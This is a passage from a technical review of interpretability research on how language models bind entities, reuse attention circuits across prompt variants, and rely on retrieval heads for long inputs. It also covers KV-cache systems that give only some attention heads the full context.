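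To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and set aside 30 percent of the combinations for validation and testing. They compared predicted and actual probabilities by Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task, by the member of the group that the question asked for:

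| Version of the formula | First member | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, position without blur | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, with blur | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, without blur | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
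| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. The older account, in which position alone selects a single group, averages 0.44, and a uniform guess averages 0.50. This comparison is harsh on the older account, which puts all the probability on one group and so gets no credit for a near miss. Allowing the positional signal to blur raises the average for position alone to 0.76. More than half of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 therefore comes from describing position more accurately, and the rest comes from the two additional mechanisms.

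Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results on the same task, with the full formula scoring 0.92 to 0.94. Position alone scored 0.53 to 0.56, about the same as a uniform guess, which scored 0.54 to 0.58.

### More items or more tokens

A list of 20 groups has more items to confuse and more tokens to read than a list of three. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated these two effects by padding shorter lists until they were as long as the 20-group list, using remarks such as "this is a known fact", which mention nothing the model needs to track. The padded lists gave almost the same results as unpadded lists with the same number of groups, so the change was caused by the number of items, not the number of tokens.

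This conclusion holds for a narrow range of lengths. Twenty groups, each stated in a clause like "the pen is in box A", come to only about 150 tokens. In another experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on a task in which each object is in a lettered box. They kept 20 groups and inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, for a total of up to about 10,000 tokens.

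The mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same as the input grew to about ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, while the positional mechanism and answers near the position it predicts became slightly more common. The positional signal also blurred. At 10,000 tokens it had almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained fairly strong in the second half.

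Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the weaker lexical signal and noisier positional signal together might explain why models get lost in the middle. Their explanation concerns whether the model can tell similar items apart, unlike other theories of the U-shaped curve, which concern how strongly each part of the input influences the final token. The explanation fits the data only loosely. The blur at 10,000 tokens covers the second to tenth groups, which make up the first half of the list rather than its middle. The results also show only which signal prevailed after a patch, not how often the unpatched model made mistakes.

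The model's design may also explain the early blur. Half the layers in Gemma-2 models can attend only to the nearest 4,096 tokens, so at 10,000 tokens the question cannot attend directly to the first half of the list in those layers. The longest inputs also exceed the 8,192 tokens the models are built to handle. Repeating the experiment on a model without these limits, such as Llama-3.1-8B, would show whether the blur is general.

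The lexical mechanism weakens here, whereas Oskin found that retrieval by a shared word survives at long range. Differences between the tests may explain this apparent conflict. Oskin's documents had only three similar needles, compared with 19 competing groups here, and Oskin measured correct answers on ordinary prompts. A lexical signal that loses to position more often may still be strong enough to find the right item when nothing opposes it.

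Behavioural tests also show that the number of items matters. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists of names with assigned tasks and recorded the smallest number of pairs at which recall fell below the midpoint between single-pair accuracy and chance. The median threshold was 3 pairs for models with pre-2023 training methods and 16 for newer ones. For Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the threshold was between 3 and 6. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in Pythia and one other model family using two-pair lists, which are only slightly shorter than the lists on which these Pythia models begin to fail.

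### Which heads use these signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the whole state of the final token, which combines the output of many heads. A change in the mixture could therefore come from the same heads, as in version (b), or from different ones, as in version (a).

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of nine objects in boxes and found nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30 percent of the time. They compared queries and keys that matched in order with pairs that did not, to isolate the directions in which a head represents an item's place in the list. They used the same method for the object's identity. The heads typically represented place in two or three dimensions and identity in nine or ten.

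Swapping either kind of information between the keys of two boxes moved some of the head's attention from the correct box to the other, and swapping both moved most of it. One head can therefore combine positional and lexical matching, as version (b) requires, and a shift from one kind of matching to the other would not need new heads. But Lee and colleagues used only short lists, so they did not observe such a shift.

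Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced a complete circuit for a harder task. The prompt describes the contents of three boxes, then a swap between two of them, and ends with a question about what one box contains. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer 89 percent of questions correctly. The full model answered 100 percent correctly, and random sets of 38 heads answered 34 percent correctly, which is about chance. The model computed the effect of the swap only at the question, instead of updating its record of the boxes when it processed the description of the swap. It then retrieved the object from the place where the text first mentioned it.

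If models generally match names to facts only when the question arrives, they have to go back to the original statement, however far away it is. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) supports this. In a test with two entities, each with its own colours, an entity's token carried only slightly more information about its own colours than about the other's. That difference disappeared within about 16 filler sentences, so the model had to read the colours again from the original statement.

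### Other prompts and other architectures

The mixture also depends on the task and the form of the prompt. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found a similar positional blur when a prompt described items being removed from boxes, but little or none when the prompt began with two worked examples. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) fitted a mixture of this general kind to models' pronoun choices. Gender stereotypes and the most recent pronoun explained most of the behaviour, and binding each person to the right pronoun added little. The weights fitted to lists of musicians or boxes are therefore unlikely to apply to documents in general, even if some of the mechanisms do.

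Training data also affects how models match names to facts. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text used position to bind up to eight objects, while models also trained on images matched the objects' content.

The largest follow-up, *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026), compared architectures by repeating the patching experiment on 22 models with 20 groups per list. Thirteen of these models apply RoPE in the same way in every layer, as did all the models in the original study. The other nine are hybrids, in which some layers encode position differently or not at all. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in every standard RoPE model and at most 0.53 in every hybrid.

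The gap between the two groups is small, and the claim that RoPE models rely "primarily" on position needs qualifying. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 RoPE models, but it was more common than the other two combined in only four. Across the 22 models, 6.5 to 43 percent of patched answers matched neither the original answer nor one predicted by any of the three mechanisms.

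A controlled comparison makes the effect of architecture more convincing. Enouen and Galhotra used three models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. One applies RoPE in every layer, and all its layers can attend to the whole input. In the other two, half the layers are local, meaning that they can attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. One of these keeps RoPE everywhere, and the other removes it from the layers that can attend to the whole input. The table gives percentages for the versions trained on inputs of 16,000 tokens:

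| Measure | RoPE, no local layers | RoPE, half local | RoPE only in local layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional answers after patching | 17.6 | 19.4 | 10.0 |
| Lexical answers after patching | 56.6 | 46.6 | 68.6 |
| Classifier accuracy for place in list | 94.8 | 91.6 | 82.7 |
| Finding every value of one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Choosing among four unrelated keys | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Choosing among four keys that share two of four words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |

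The first three rows come from lists of 20 boxes, and the last three from inputs of 16,000 tokens. Removing RoPE from the layers with full reach nearly halved the share of positional answers and made an item's place harder to read from the model's states. On long inputs, the model without RoPE in those layers was much better at collecting everything that matched a key but worse at selecting one key among similar ones. Enouen and Galhotra argue that a model that matches content finds relevant text easily but confuses items with similar content.

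A mixture measured on short lists thus gives some indication of how these models fail on inputs roughly a hundred times longer, but two results do not fit. The model with local layers and RoPE throughout also became worse at choosing among similar keys, although its share of positional answers did not fall. One of the biggest gains for the model with RoPE only in local layers was on one of RULER's own tasks with competing keys, where this argument would imply a loss.

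## Circuits from short prompts tested on changed prompts

The binding experiments showed that a model's mixture of mechanisms can shift as a list grows. Researchers have also tested circuits on prompts with changes such as extra mentions of a name, a different name order, rarer words and longer numbers. They mostly found that the model used the same heads, though these heads received different information. Hardly any of these tests changed the length of the prompt.

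### Extra mentions of a name

On the standard account, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small finds the names in a sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which this procedure should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses of the usual prompt, so Mary and John each occur twice. A longer variant adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs more often than John. The right answer is still "Mary".

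The table gives the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" for the full model, for the original circuit, and for a new circuit that Nainani and colleagues traced separately for each kind of prompt:

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit | Connections in new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 120 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 130 |

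With two mentions, the full model still makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". The original circuit does better than the full model on both variants. This is evidence against the circuit as an explanation of the model, because it should do worse on the same prompts as the model does.

This happened because researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the duplicate-token heads, so those heads can detect that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary", which leads the name movers to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues named this effect S2 Hacking, after the second mention of the subject.

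The new circuits use the same 26 heads as the original and all of its 110 connections. Each extra mention of Mary adds ten connections, which carry information about that mention to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Nainani and colleagues searched the rest of the model for more name movers and found none with a substantial effect. But the new circuits account for only 77 to 78 percent of the model's logit difference, compared with 90 percent for the original circuit on the original prompts.

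When both names are repeated, something other than repetition must determine which one the model suppresses. A previous-token head in layer 2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first, seems to be partly responsible. The model does better when that name is Mary. The model therefore used the same heads on the new prompts, but the proposed procedure no longer described what they did.

The longest variant adds only eight words, yet the model's logit difference falls by almost two thirds. Two added sentences are not enough to predict what the same heads would do in a long story that names Mary and John dozens of times each.

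### One head with different inputs

A circuit averaged over many prompts can hide differences between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every indirect-object prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts from a head that attends strongly to a token and identifies the earlier components responsible. It splits the head's QK half into separate directions, measures what each component contributes along each direction, and removes the largest contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

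The prompts had 15 wordings and two name orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the recipient's name came before or after the giver's. In Pythia-160M, they clustered mainly by wording. Changing a prompt without changing the task can therefore alter the circuit, and which changes matter depends on the model.

Both clusters in GPT-2 small include name-mover head 9 in layer 9, but its input differs sharply between them. When the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the name mover uses that mark. When the recipient comes first, the mark cannot apply, and the name mover relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. But the researchers measured the difference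 between the signals directly, so it doesn't depend on the descriptions.

Translating the prompts gave a similar result. A multilingual model used shared components for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits with different connections may perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in which only the rarity of the words changed. Each prompt has 21 tokens: five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and the first five words again. The model must then produce the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture, which gave five conditions. For each condition, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models,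 75 in all.

Most of the apparent difference between circuits from different bands was noise in the extraction. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 15 percent of the connections found in any condition occurred in all five, which made the circuits look specialised. But repeated extractions from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. At an overlap of 0.385, two circuits of equal size share only about 56 percent of their connections.

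To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections common to all conditions and added those found in only one band. The added connections helped the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as their own, whereas connections specialized for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. Connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The standard copying mechanism, which pairs previous-token heads with induction heads, was almost entirely within the connections shared by all conditions.

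The procedure can detect real differences. In small models trained on a task with two rules that relied on different components, it found circuits that differed in both structure and function. For word rarity, it found no reliable sign of separate mechanisms. The study calls this misleading pattern phantom specialisation.

They also found that a common way of scoring circuits is too lenient. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

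The same problem arises when comparing circuits from short and long inputs. Finding different heads or connections in the two circuits would not establish version (a), in which different heads perform the task on long inputs. A researcher would also need to know how much two circuits extracted at the same length differ, and whether the short-input and long-input circuits each work at the other length.

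### Sums with longer numbers

The closest of these studies to a test of length concerns arithmetic. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asked whether Gemma-2-2B uses the same circuit for additions of different sizes. Instead of declaring each connection in or out of a circuit, Sun gave every connection $e$ an importance score:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\,]$$

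Here $L$ measures the model's performance on problem $x$ with answer $y$, and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with connection $e$ ablated. If we rank the connections by this score separately for two kinds of problem, the correlation between the rankings shows how similar the two circuits are.

Each number had one to eight digits, which gave 64 kinds of problem. When a correlation of 0.4 counted as similar, all 64 formed one family. At 0.6 they split into roughly five, according to how the lengths of the two numbers compared. Adding two seven-digit numbers resembled adding two eight-digit numbers, but adding a two-digit number to a seven-digit number did not, although that problem is shorter. Problems with the longer number first also fell into different families from those with it second, and accuracy could differ between them by more than 20 percent.

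Sun tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions of one to nine words. Some contained only "not" and a truth value, so brackets could not change the answer. The model's accuracy fell by 40 percent when Sun added brackets to these expressions, and its circuits differed significantly with and without brackets.

Different rankings do not prove different mechanisms by the standard of Bayat Makou and colleagues, and Sun accepts that two circuits can carry out the same procedure. A rank correlation over more than 79,000 connections also weights the order of trivial connections as heavily as that of important ones. The accuracy gaps make a real difference in mechanism more likely, but the structure of the problem seems to matter more than its length.

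Sun also gives a general reason to expect reuse, which is that a model that learned a separate algorithm for every input length would run out of capacity and fail beyond some length. This argument counts against a version of (a) in which each length has its own heads, but not against one in which the model switches once from one set of heads to another.

### Are name movers retrieval heads?

Like retrieval heads, name movers copy a word from earlier in the text. A name mover meets Wu and colleagues' criterion for copying a token if it gives its largest attention weight to "Mary" as the model writes "Mary". The 2022 short-prompt study may therefore have found retrieval heads two years before they had that name.

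In a needle test, the question directs attention by describing what to find, whereas the S-inhibition heads mainly direct the name movers' attention away from one name. In a novel with 50 characters, that would still leave 49 candidates. A name mover could work as a retrieval head in a long document only if other heads supplied a more specific query. This is plausible, given the finding that one name mover works with different signals for the two name orders. The same heads would then be working by a different mechanism, as in version (b).

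Direct evidence would require running both tests on one model. Neither Nainani and colleagues nor Franco and colleagues computed retrieval scores for the name movers, and Wu and colleagues compared their retrieval heads with induction heads instead. The models are also an obstacle, because GPT-2 small accepts at most 1,024 tokens, barely more than the shortest of Wu and colleagues' needle tests.

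Gemma-2-2B would be a better choice because it accepts 8,192 tokens and Franco and colleagues have already traced indirect-object circuits in it. A researcher could rank its heads by retrieval score, check where the name movers rank, and then ablate them during a needle test.

Some indirect evidence, limited to short prompts, suggests that different copying tasks share heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues, which found that the circuits for identifying indirect objects and for naming an object's colour shared about 78 percent of their heads in GPT-2 Medium.

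### Why circuit studies use short prompts

One obstacle is the size of the attention patterns, which grows with the square of the input length. For an input of 32,000 tokens, the patterns of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would fill about two terabytes, at two bytes per entry. Ordinary software avoids storing whole patterns by computing attention in small blocks, but this leaves researchers with no whole pattern to inspect.

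Retrieval scores need much less memory, because they use attention only from the few tokens of the answer. For a ten-token answer, that is about 330 million numbers, or two thirds of a gigabyte. This helps explain why studies of retrieval heads use prompts of up to 50,000 tokens, while circuit studies rarely use more than a few dozen.

Circuit discovery also takes many runs of the model. According to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), most methods need one intervention per candidate connection. Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 candidate connections, even counting each only once across all token positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their extractions, with 21-token prompts and models no larger than Pythia-1.4B. Longer inputs require more compute for every run, and treating each position separately would multiply the number of connections.

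Interchange interventions need pairs of prompts that match position by position, and long natural documents rarely match this way. Matched pairs are easier to make for needle tests, because the experimenter can write two needles of equal length and keep the haystack the same. For those tests, the need for matched prompts is a weak reason to use only short inputs.

Attribution graphs, a newer method, trace how features (interpretable patterns of activity inside the model) influence one another and the output on a single input. To make these influences additive, the method fixes the attention weights at their values for that input. This limitation matters especially for retrieval. In the "Rome" example, the graph would show what the head carries from "Rome" to the output, but not why the attention weight is 0.84. If a long input cuts that weight to 0.02, the graph would not explain the drop,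 which is the change that needs explaining.

### Tools that reduce the cost

Draye and colleagues train models with sparse attention, which makes the attention patterns simpler. For a short copying prompt, they needed 61 heads to explain 90 percent of ordinary GPT-2's preference for the right answer, but only 9 for the sparse version. Across their tasks, they needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections for the sparse models.

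Sparsity also helps with attribution graphs, because most pairs of positions no longer exchange information. Working out which heads are responsible for each link in a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. Because few heads remained, Draye and colleagues could also trace which features shaped those heads' queries and keys, and so partly explain the attention that the graph holds fixed.

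But the training changes the model, so a circuit in the sparse version is weak evidence about the original. On the indirect-object task and a number-comparison task, only 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in the sparse and ordinary versions of GPT-2. The attention sink also nearly disappeared after the first few layers of the sparse version. No circuits were traced in the model with a window of 8,192 tokens.

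ACC++ leaves the model unchanged. It needs one run per prompt and no matching second prompt, which removes two of the obstacles to longer inputs. It also explains why a head attends where it does, which attribution graphs do not. Franco and colleagues demonstrated it on prompts of a sentence or two. It would have to handle far more competing tokens in a long document. It also does not trace what causes an MLP to send a given signal.

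In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) gave up detail for scale. They treated attention patterns as images and trained a vision model on 72 million of them to fill in hidden patches. The patterns came from StarCoder2 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters completing real Java code, which contains the irrelevant material that hand-written prompts leave out. They could predict from the patterns alone whether a completion would be correct, with 55 to 70 percent accuracy depending on the task. Removing selected heads improved completions by up to 13.6 percent, but performance collapsed when they removed too many.

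Katzy and colleagues cut every input to exactly 256 tokens, and their method would be hard to extend to much longer inputs. Each patch covers 32 by 32 tokens, so an input of 256 tokens has 36 patches on or below the diagonal, while one of 32,000 tokens would have about 500,000. They present the method as a way to choose heads for closer study, not for tracing circuits.

Models designed to be simpler from the start have so far been very small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories, and lists long-range dependencies among the things a model of this size cannot represent.

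### Reusable parts or results for one kind of prompt

Many researchers treat circuits as assemblies of reusable parts. On this view, short prompts are the right place to find the parts, because the experimenter controls every token and each experiment takes little compute. Induction heads are the best example. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that they are likely to recur across models because matching earlier sequences is an obvious way to predict the next token. The same reasoning can be extended from models to prompts, since text of any length contains repetition. The 26 heads that reappeared in the indirect-object variants and the common core of the copying circuits also support this view.

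The opposing view is that a circuit describes a model only on the inputs used to test it. S2 Hacking is good evidence for this. The original circuit gave the right answers on the new prompts, but for a reason that did not apply to the full model, and this flaw went unnoticed until someone changed the prompts. Katzy and colleagues object that hand-made prompts lack the noise and irrelevant context of real data. Long inputs differ from these prompts in the same way, because they consist mostly of such context.

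The evidence that models reuse heads across prompts is much stronger than the evidence that explanations of those heads still hold. Name mover heads kept copying names when the prompt changed, but the signals that determined which name they copied changed. Finding the right passage among thousands in a long input depends on those signals, so a short-prompt account is most likely to fail in how it explains them.

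Researchers can test the heads on long inputs without tracing a new circuit. They can insert filler between the two clauses of the indirect-object prompt and ablate the 26 heads, or their counterparts in a larger model. This requires no stored attention patterns or matched pairs, and it takes little more compute than running the model on the long input. The compute needed for circuit discovery is therefore no reason to leave short-prompt heads untested at 100,000 tokens.

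## Systems that give only some heads the whole context

Ablation can show that a model needs certain heads, but not that those heads are enough. To save memory, engineers let a chosen fraction of the heads read the whole input, restrict the others to recent text, and measure how much worse the model performs. If it performs almost as well, the chosen heads are enough for reading distant text on the tasks tested. In experiments of this kind, RazorAttention kept full access for about 15 percent of heads, and Autonomy-of-Heads kept it for half.

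### What the restriction saves

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 32 heads each. As in many recent models, groups of heads share one set of stored keys and values. Each group here has eight heads, so the model has 192 groups. For every token, each group stores a key and a value with 128 entries each, which together take 512 bytes at two bytes per entry. For an input of 128,000 tokens, the KV cache takes 192 × 512 × 128,000 bytes, or about 12.6 GB. If 48 groups (25 percent) keep the keys and values for the whole input and the other 144 keep only those for the latest 1,024 tokens, the cache shrinks to about 3.2 GB.

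The saving depends on how the heads that need the whole input are distributed, because the software can drop a group's cache entries only if none of its eight heads needs them. Suppose 210 of the model's 1,536 heads need the whole input. They would occupy only 27 groups if they were packed together, but if they were scattered at random, about 69 percent of the groups would contain at least one, and most of the cache would have to stay.

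### Learned gates and a router

In an early system, *DuoAttention* (2024), a learned gate for each head chooses between attention to the whole input and attention to recent tokens only. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Attention*, retrained this system on their own data, with full access for 30 percent of the groups, and compared it with two versions of their own. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B on LongBench-E, a set of realistic long-document tasks, and on RULER:

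| System | LongBench-E, average | LongBench-E, multi-document questions | RULER, 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for all heads | 53.3 | 51.9 | 92.9 | 89.5 | 80.1 | 72.3 |
| *DuoAttention* | 51.8 | 45.2 | 87.2 | 67.0 | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| Elastic, others read recent text | 53.4 | 48.9 | 89.9 | 80.2 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Elastic, others read selected blocks | 52.7 | 52.9 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 78.9 | 68.5 |

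The learned gates lowered the LongBench-E average by only 1.5 points, but they lowered scores on questions that draw on several documents by 6.6 points. The average hides that loss because scores on summaries and code stayed stable. On RULER, the gated model kept 94 percent of the intact model's score at 8,000 tokens, 72 percent at 128,000 and 59 percent at 256,000. Longer inputs may require additional heads, as in version (a). But a fixed-size window of recent tokens also covers a smaller part of a longer input, and the training inputs were no longer than 64,000 tokens.

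Elastic Attention replaces the fixed gates with a router, a small network that uses the key vectors of each new input to select which groups get full access. Tang, Qiu and colleagues trained only the router, so the heads themselves could not adapt. When the other heads were limited to recent text, the router gave full access to 21 percent of Llama's groups on code tasks and 37 percent on multi-document questions.

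This difference is partly the researchers' choice. In a preliminary test, restricting more heads hardly affected summaries, but beyond a certain point it sharply reduced accuracy on questions. They therefore trained the router towards giving no heads full access on summaries, code and learning from examples, and 30 percent of heads full access on questions. But the router also treated LongBench-E's synthetic tasks much like questions, although its training did not include that type of task. In Qwen3-4B, some heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers, had full access on all six types of task, while others had it only on some.

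The last two rows of the table differ in what the heads without full access can read. In the last row they can read selected blocks of text at any distance, and the model loses only 1.2 points at 128,000 tokens, compared with 12 points when they can read only recent text. The last version did better even though it gave full access to fewer groups on RULER (28 percent on average, against 35). Evidently, these heads also contribute to retrieval from distant text.

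### Keeping 15 percent

In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) presented RTPurbo, which gave fewer heads full access and lost less performance. To choose the heads, they put the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and ranked heads by how much they attended from the second copy to the first. In Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the top 210 heads got full access. That is nearly 14 percent of the heads, although the researchers report 15. The other heads could read only the first four tokens and the latest 8,192. While the model generates text, even the full-access heads read only the tokens that a lightweight index predicts will hold 90 percent of their attention. Finally, the researchers trained the model's weights for about 600 steps to match the original model's predictions.

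RTPurbo scored 90.0 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, compared with 89.7 for the original model. At 64,000 tokens it scored 85.5 against 86.2, and on LongBench it scored 54.2 against 53.8. Training explains little of this, since RazorAttention, which needs no training, scored 88.7, 85.1 and 53.0 on the same tests with the same share of heads given the whole context. RazorAttention's losses were concentrated in a few tasks. On MuSiQue's multi-fact questions, it scored 29.2, compared with 38.3 for the original model and 35.3 for RTPurbo.

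Raising the share to 30 percent brought almost no improvement. Lowering it to 10 percent reduced the score on a RULER task with competing keys only slightly, from 98.8 to 97.4, but cut accuracy on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, from 88.2 to 79.3. Those questions are under 300 tokens long, but the model answers them with long written reasoning. An engineer who tested only retrieval from long documents would probably have accepted 10 percent.

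Even 10 percent is more than the 3 to 6 percent of heads that Wu and colleagues counted as retrieval heads. The figures do not conflict, because masking a small set of heads can break retrieval even if those heads are not sufficient for it. The heads with full access also differ in how widely they spread their attention. In an input of 64,000 tokens, one head in layer 43 put 90 percent of its attention on 21 tokens, while one in layer 24 spread the same share over 24,621. At 128,000 tokens, the counts were 42 and 39,614. The layer 43 head could be fetching a single fact, but the layer 24 head gathers information from a large part of the text.

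### Does a local head stay local?

Most of these systems rank heads once, in the intact model, and then restrict the ones that seem local. Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) object in *BOSCH* that a head's role may change once other heads lose access to distant text. Their method, also called BOSCH, lets restricted groups of heads read only the latest 1,024 tokens. For each target share of restricted groups, it searches for a set whose access to earlier text the model can do without. It first measures how well each layer tolerates restriction, then restricts more groups in the tolerant layers, and finally chooses the groups in several layers together. It judges each candidate set by accuracy on 64 needle tests of 32,000 tokens.

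These are the scores of two Qwen3 models before any retraining:

| Groups restricted | 8B, needle tests | 8B, LongBench | 14B, needle tests | 14B, LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 57.1 | 99.6 | 58.4 |
| 25% | 98.9 | 52.2 | 99.2 | 56.2 |
| 50% | 90.3 | 41.8 | 94.0 | 47.0 |
| 75% | 72.7 | 31.6 | 83.6 | 38.0 |
| 87.5% | 42.5 | 28.6 | 47.2 | 36.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter model does as well as before on needle tests when a quarter of its groups are restricted, but it loses nearly a tenth of its LongBench score. When half are restricted, it keeps 91 percent of its needle score and 73 percent of its LongBench score. The search optimises needle accuracy, so it favours heads that matter for needle tests over those that matter for other tasks.

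These losses are much larger than RTPurbo's, and the size of the window is probably a major reason. Ghaddar and colleagues also used RazorAttention's scores to choose which heads to restrict, and needle accuracy was 11.6 with 87.5 percent of the groups in Qwen3-30B-A3B restricted. Zhou and colleagues tested RazorAttention on a coding model of the same design, where it restricted about 85 percent of the heads and lost only 1 point on RULER. But it left those heads a much longer stretch of recent text, as well as the first tokens, where the attention sink is. The number of heads that need the whole context therefore depends on how much of it is still available to the others.

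BOSCH restricts different heads depending on the target share. Of the heads restricted at a 50 percent target, 15 to 16 percent had full access at 75 percent. That figure would be zero if labels were fixed and 25 percent if the two selections were unrelated. Of the heads restricted at a 25 percent target, 26 to 30 percent had full access at 50 percent, compared with 50 percent for unrelated selections. The labels are thus more stable than chance but far from permanent. Some of the turnover may be noise, since two searches at the same target would probably not choose identical heads either.

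Ghaddar and colleagues then took the heads that had been restricted at the lower share but not at the higher one, and replaced them with random heads from the larger restricted set. The 8-billion-parameter model's needle score fell from 90.3 to 79.5 at 50 percent, and from 42.5 to 20.7 at 87.5 percent. They conclude that heads that are safe to restrict alongside a few others may not be safe to restrict alongside many. This is plausible, given the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit, but the original set was already the best the search had found, so almost any swap would lower the score. A fairer control would swap in heads that no search had selected.

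Zhou and colleagues found that heads' retrieval scores hardly changed from one document to another. This is compatible with the turnover, because they measured those scores while every head could access the whole context. A head with a stable score under those conditions can still do more of the retrieval when other heads lose that access.

### When retraining changes the heads

With 75 percent of the groups restricted, training on 2.5 billion more tokens nearly restored the needle scores of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models and recovered much of the loss on LongBench. The remaining 25 percent of groups were therefore not enough in the original models, but with training the models learned to do nearly as well on needle tests with so few groups unrestricted. Because the models needed this training, the result does not show which heads they originally used.

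In *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-2-7B-80K to process its input in segments, with distant text available to only 64 of its 1,024 heads (16 in each of four layers). The retrained model scored 24.2 on LongBench-E, compared with 23.4 for the original. When they trained the model with full attention and imposed the segments only afterwards, it scored 11.9.

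The four layers are 6, 8, 11 and 18. Wu and colleagues found this model's two strongest retrieval heads in layers 15 and 16, which have no access to distant text in the retrained version. If the retrained model still retrieves distant facts, other heads must now be doing it. However, even the original model scored below 7 on both kinds of document question, so the benchmark provides little evidence about retrieval here. Most of the original model's average score came from code and learning from examples.

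### Retrieval heads as a training target

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to improve a model rather than to make it more efficient. They gave instructions from a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations to the normal model and to a copy with its retrieval heads switched off. They then trained the normal model to prefer its own answer to the copy's, using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. In one example, when asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, the copy shortens the name to "Chengdu" and gets the address wrong. Training therefore favours answers that copy details correctly from the instruction.

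In Llama-3.1-8B they switched off 40 heads, about 4 percent. As a control, they built rejected answers by switching off 40 other heads. The table gives scores on the HELMET benchmark at 128,000 tokens:

| Task | Before training | Trained against loss of retrieval heads | Trained against loss of other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling planted items | 95.1 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 58.6 | 59.7 | 59.0 |
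| Citing sources | 3.1 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Re-ranking passages | 13.7 | 18.2 | 11.4 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.8 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Long-document questions | 42.7 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| Summaries | 27.8 | 33.5 | 34.6 |
| Average | 46.4 | 48.7 | 47.2 |

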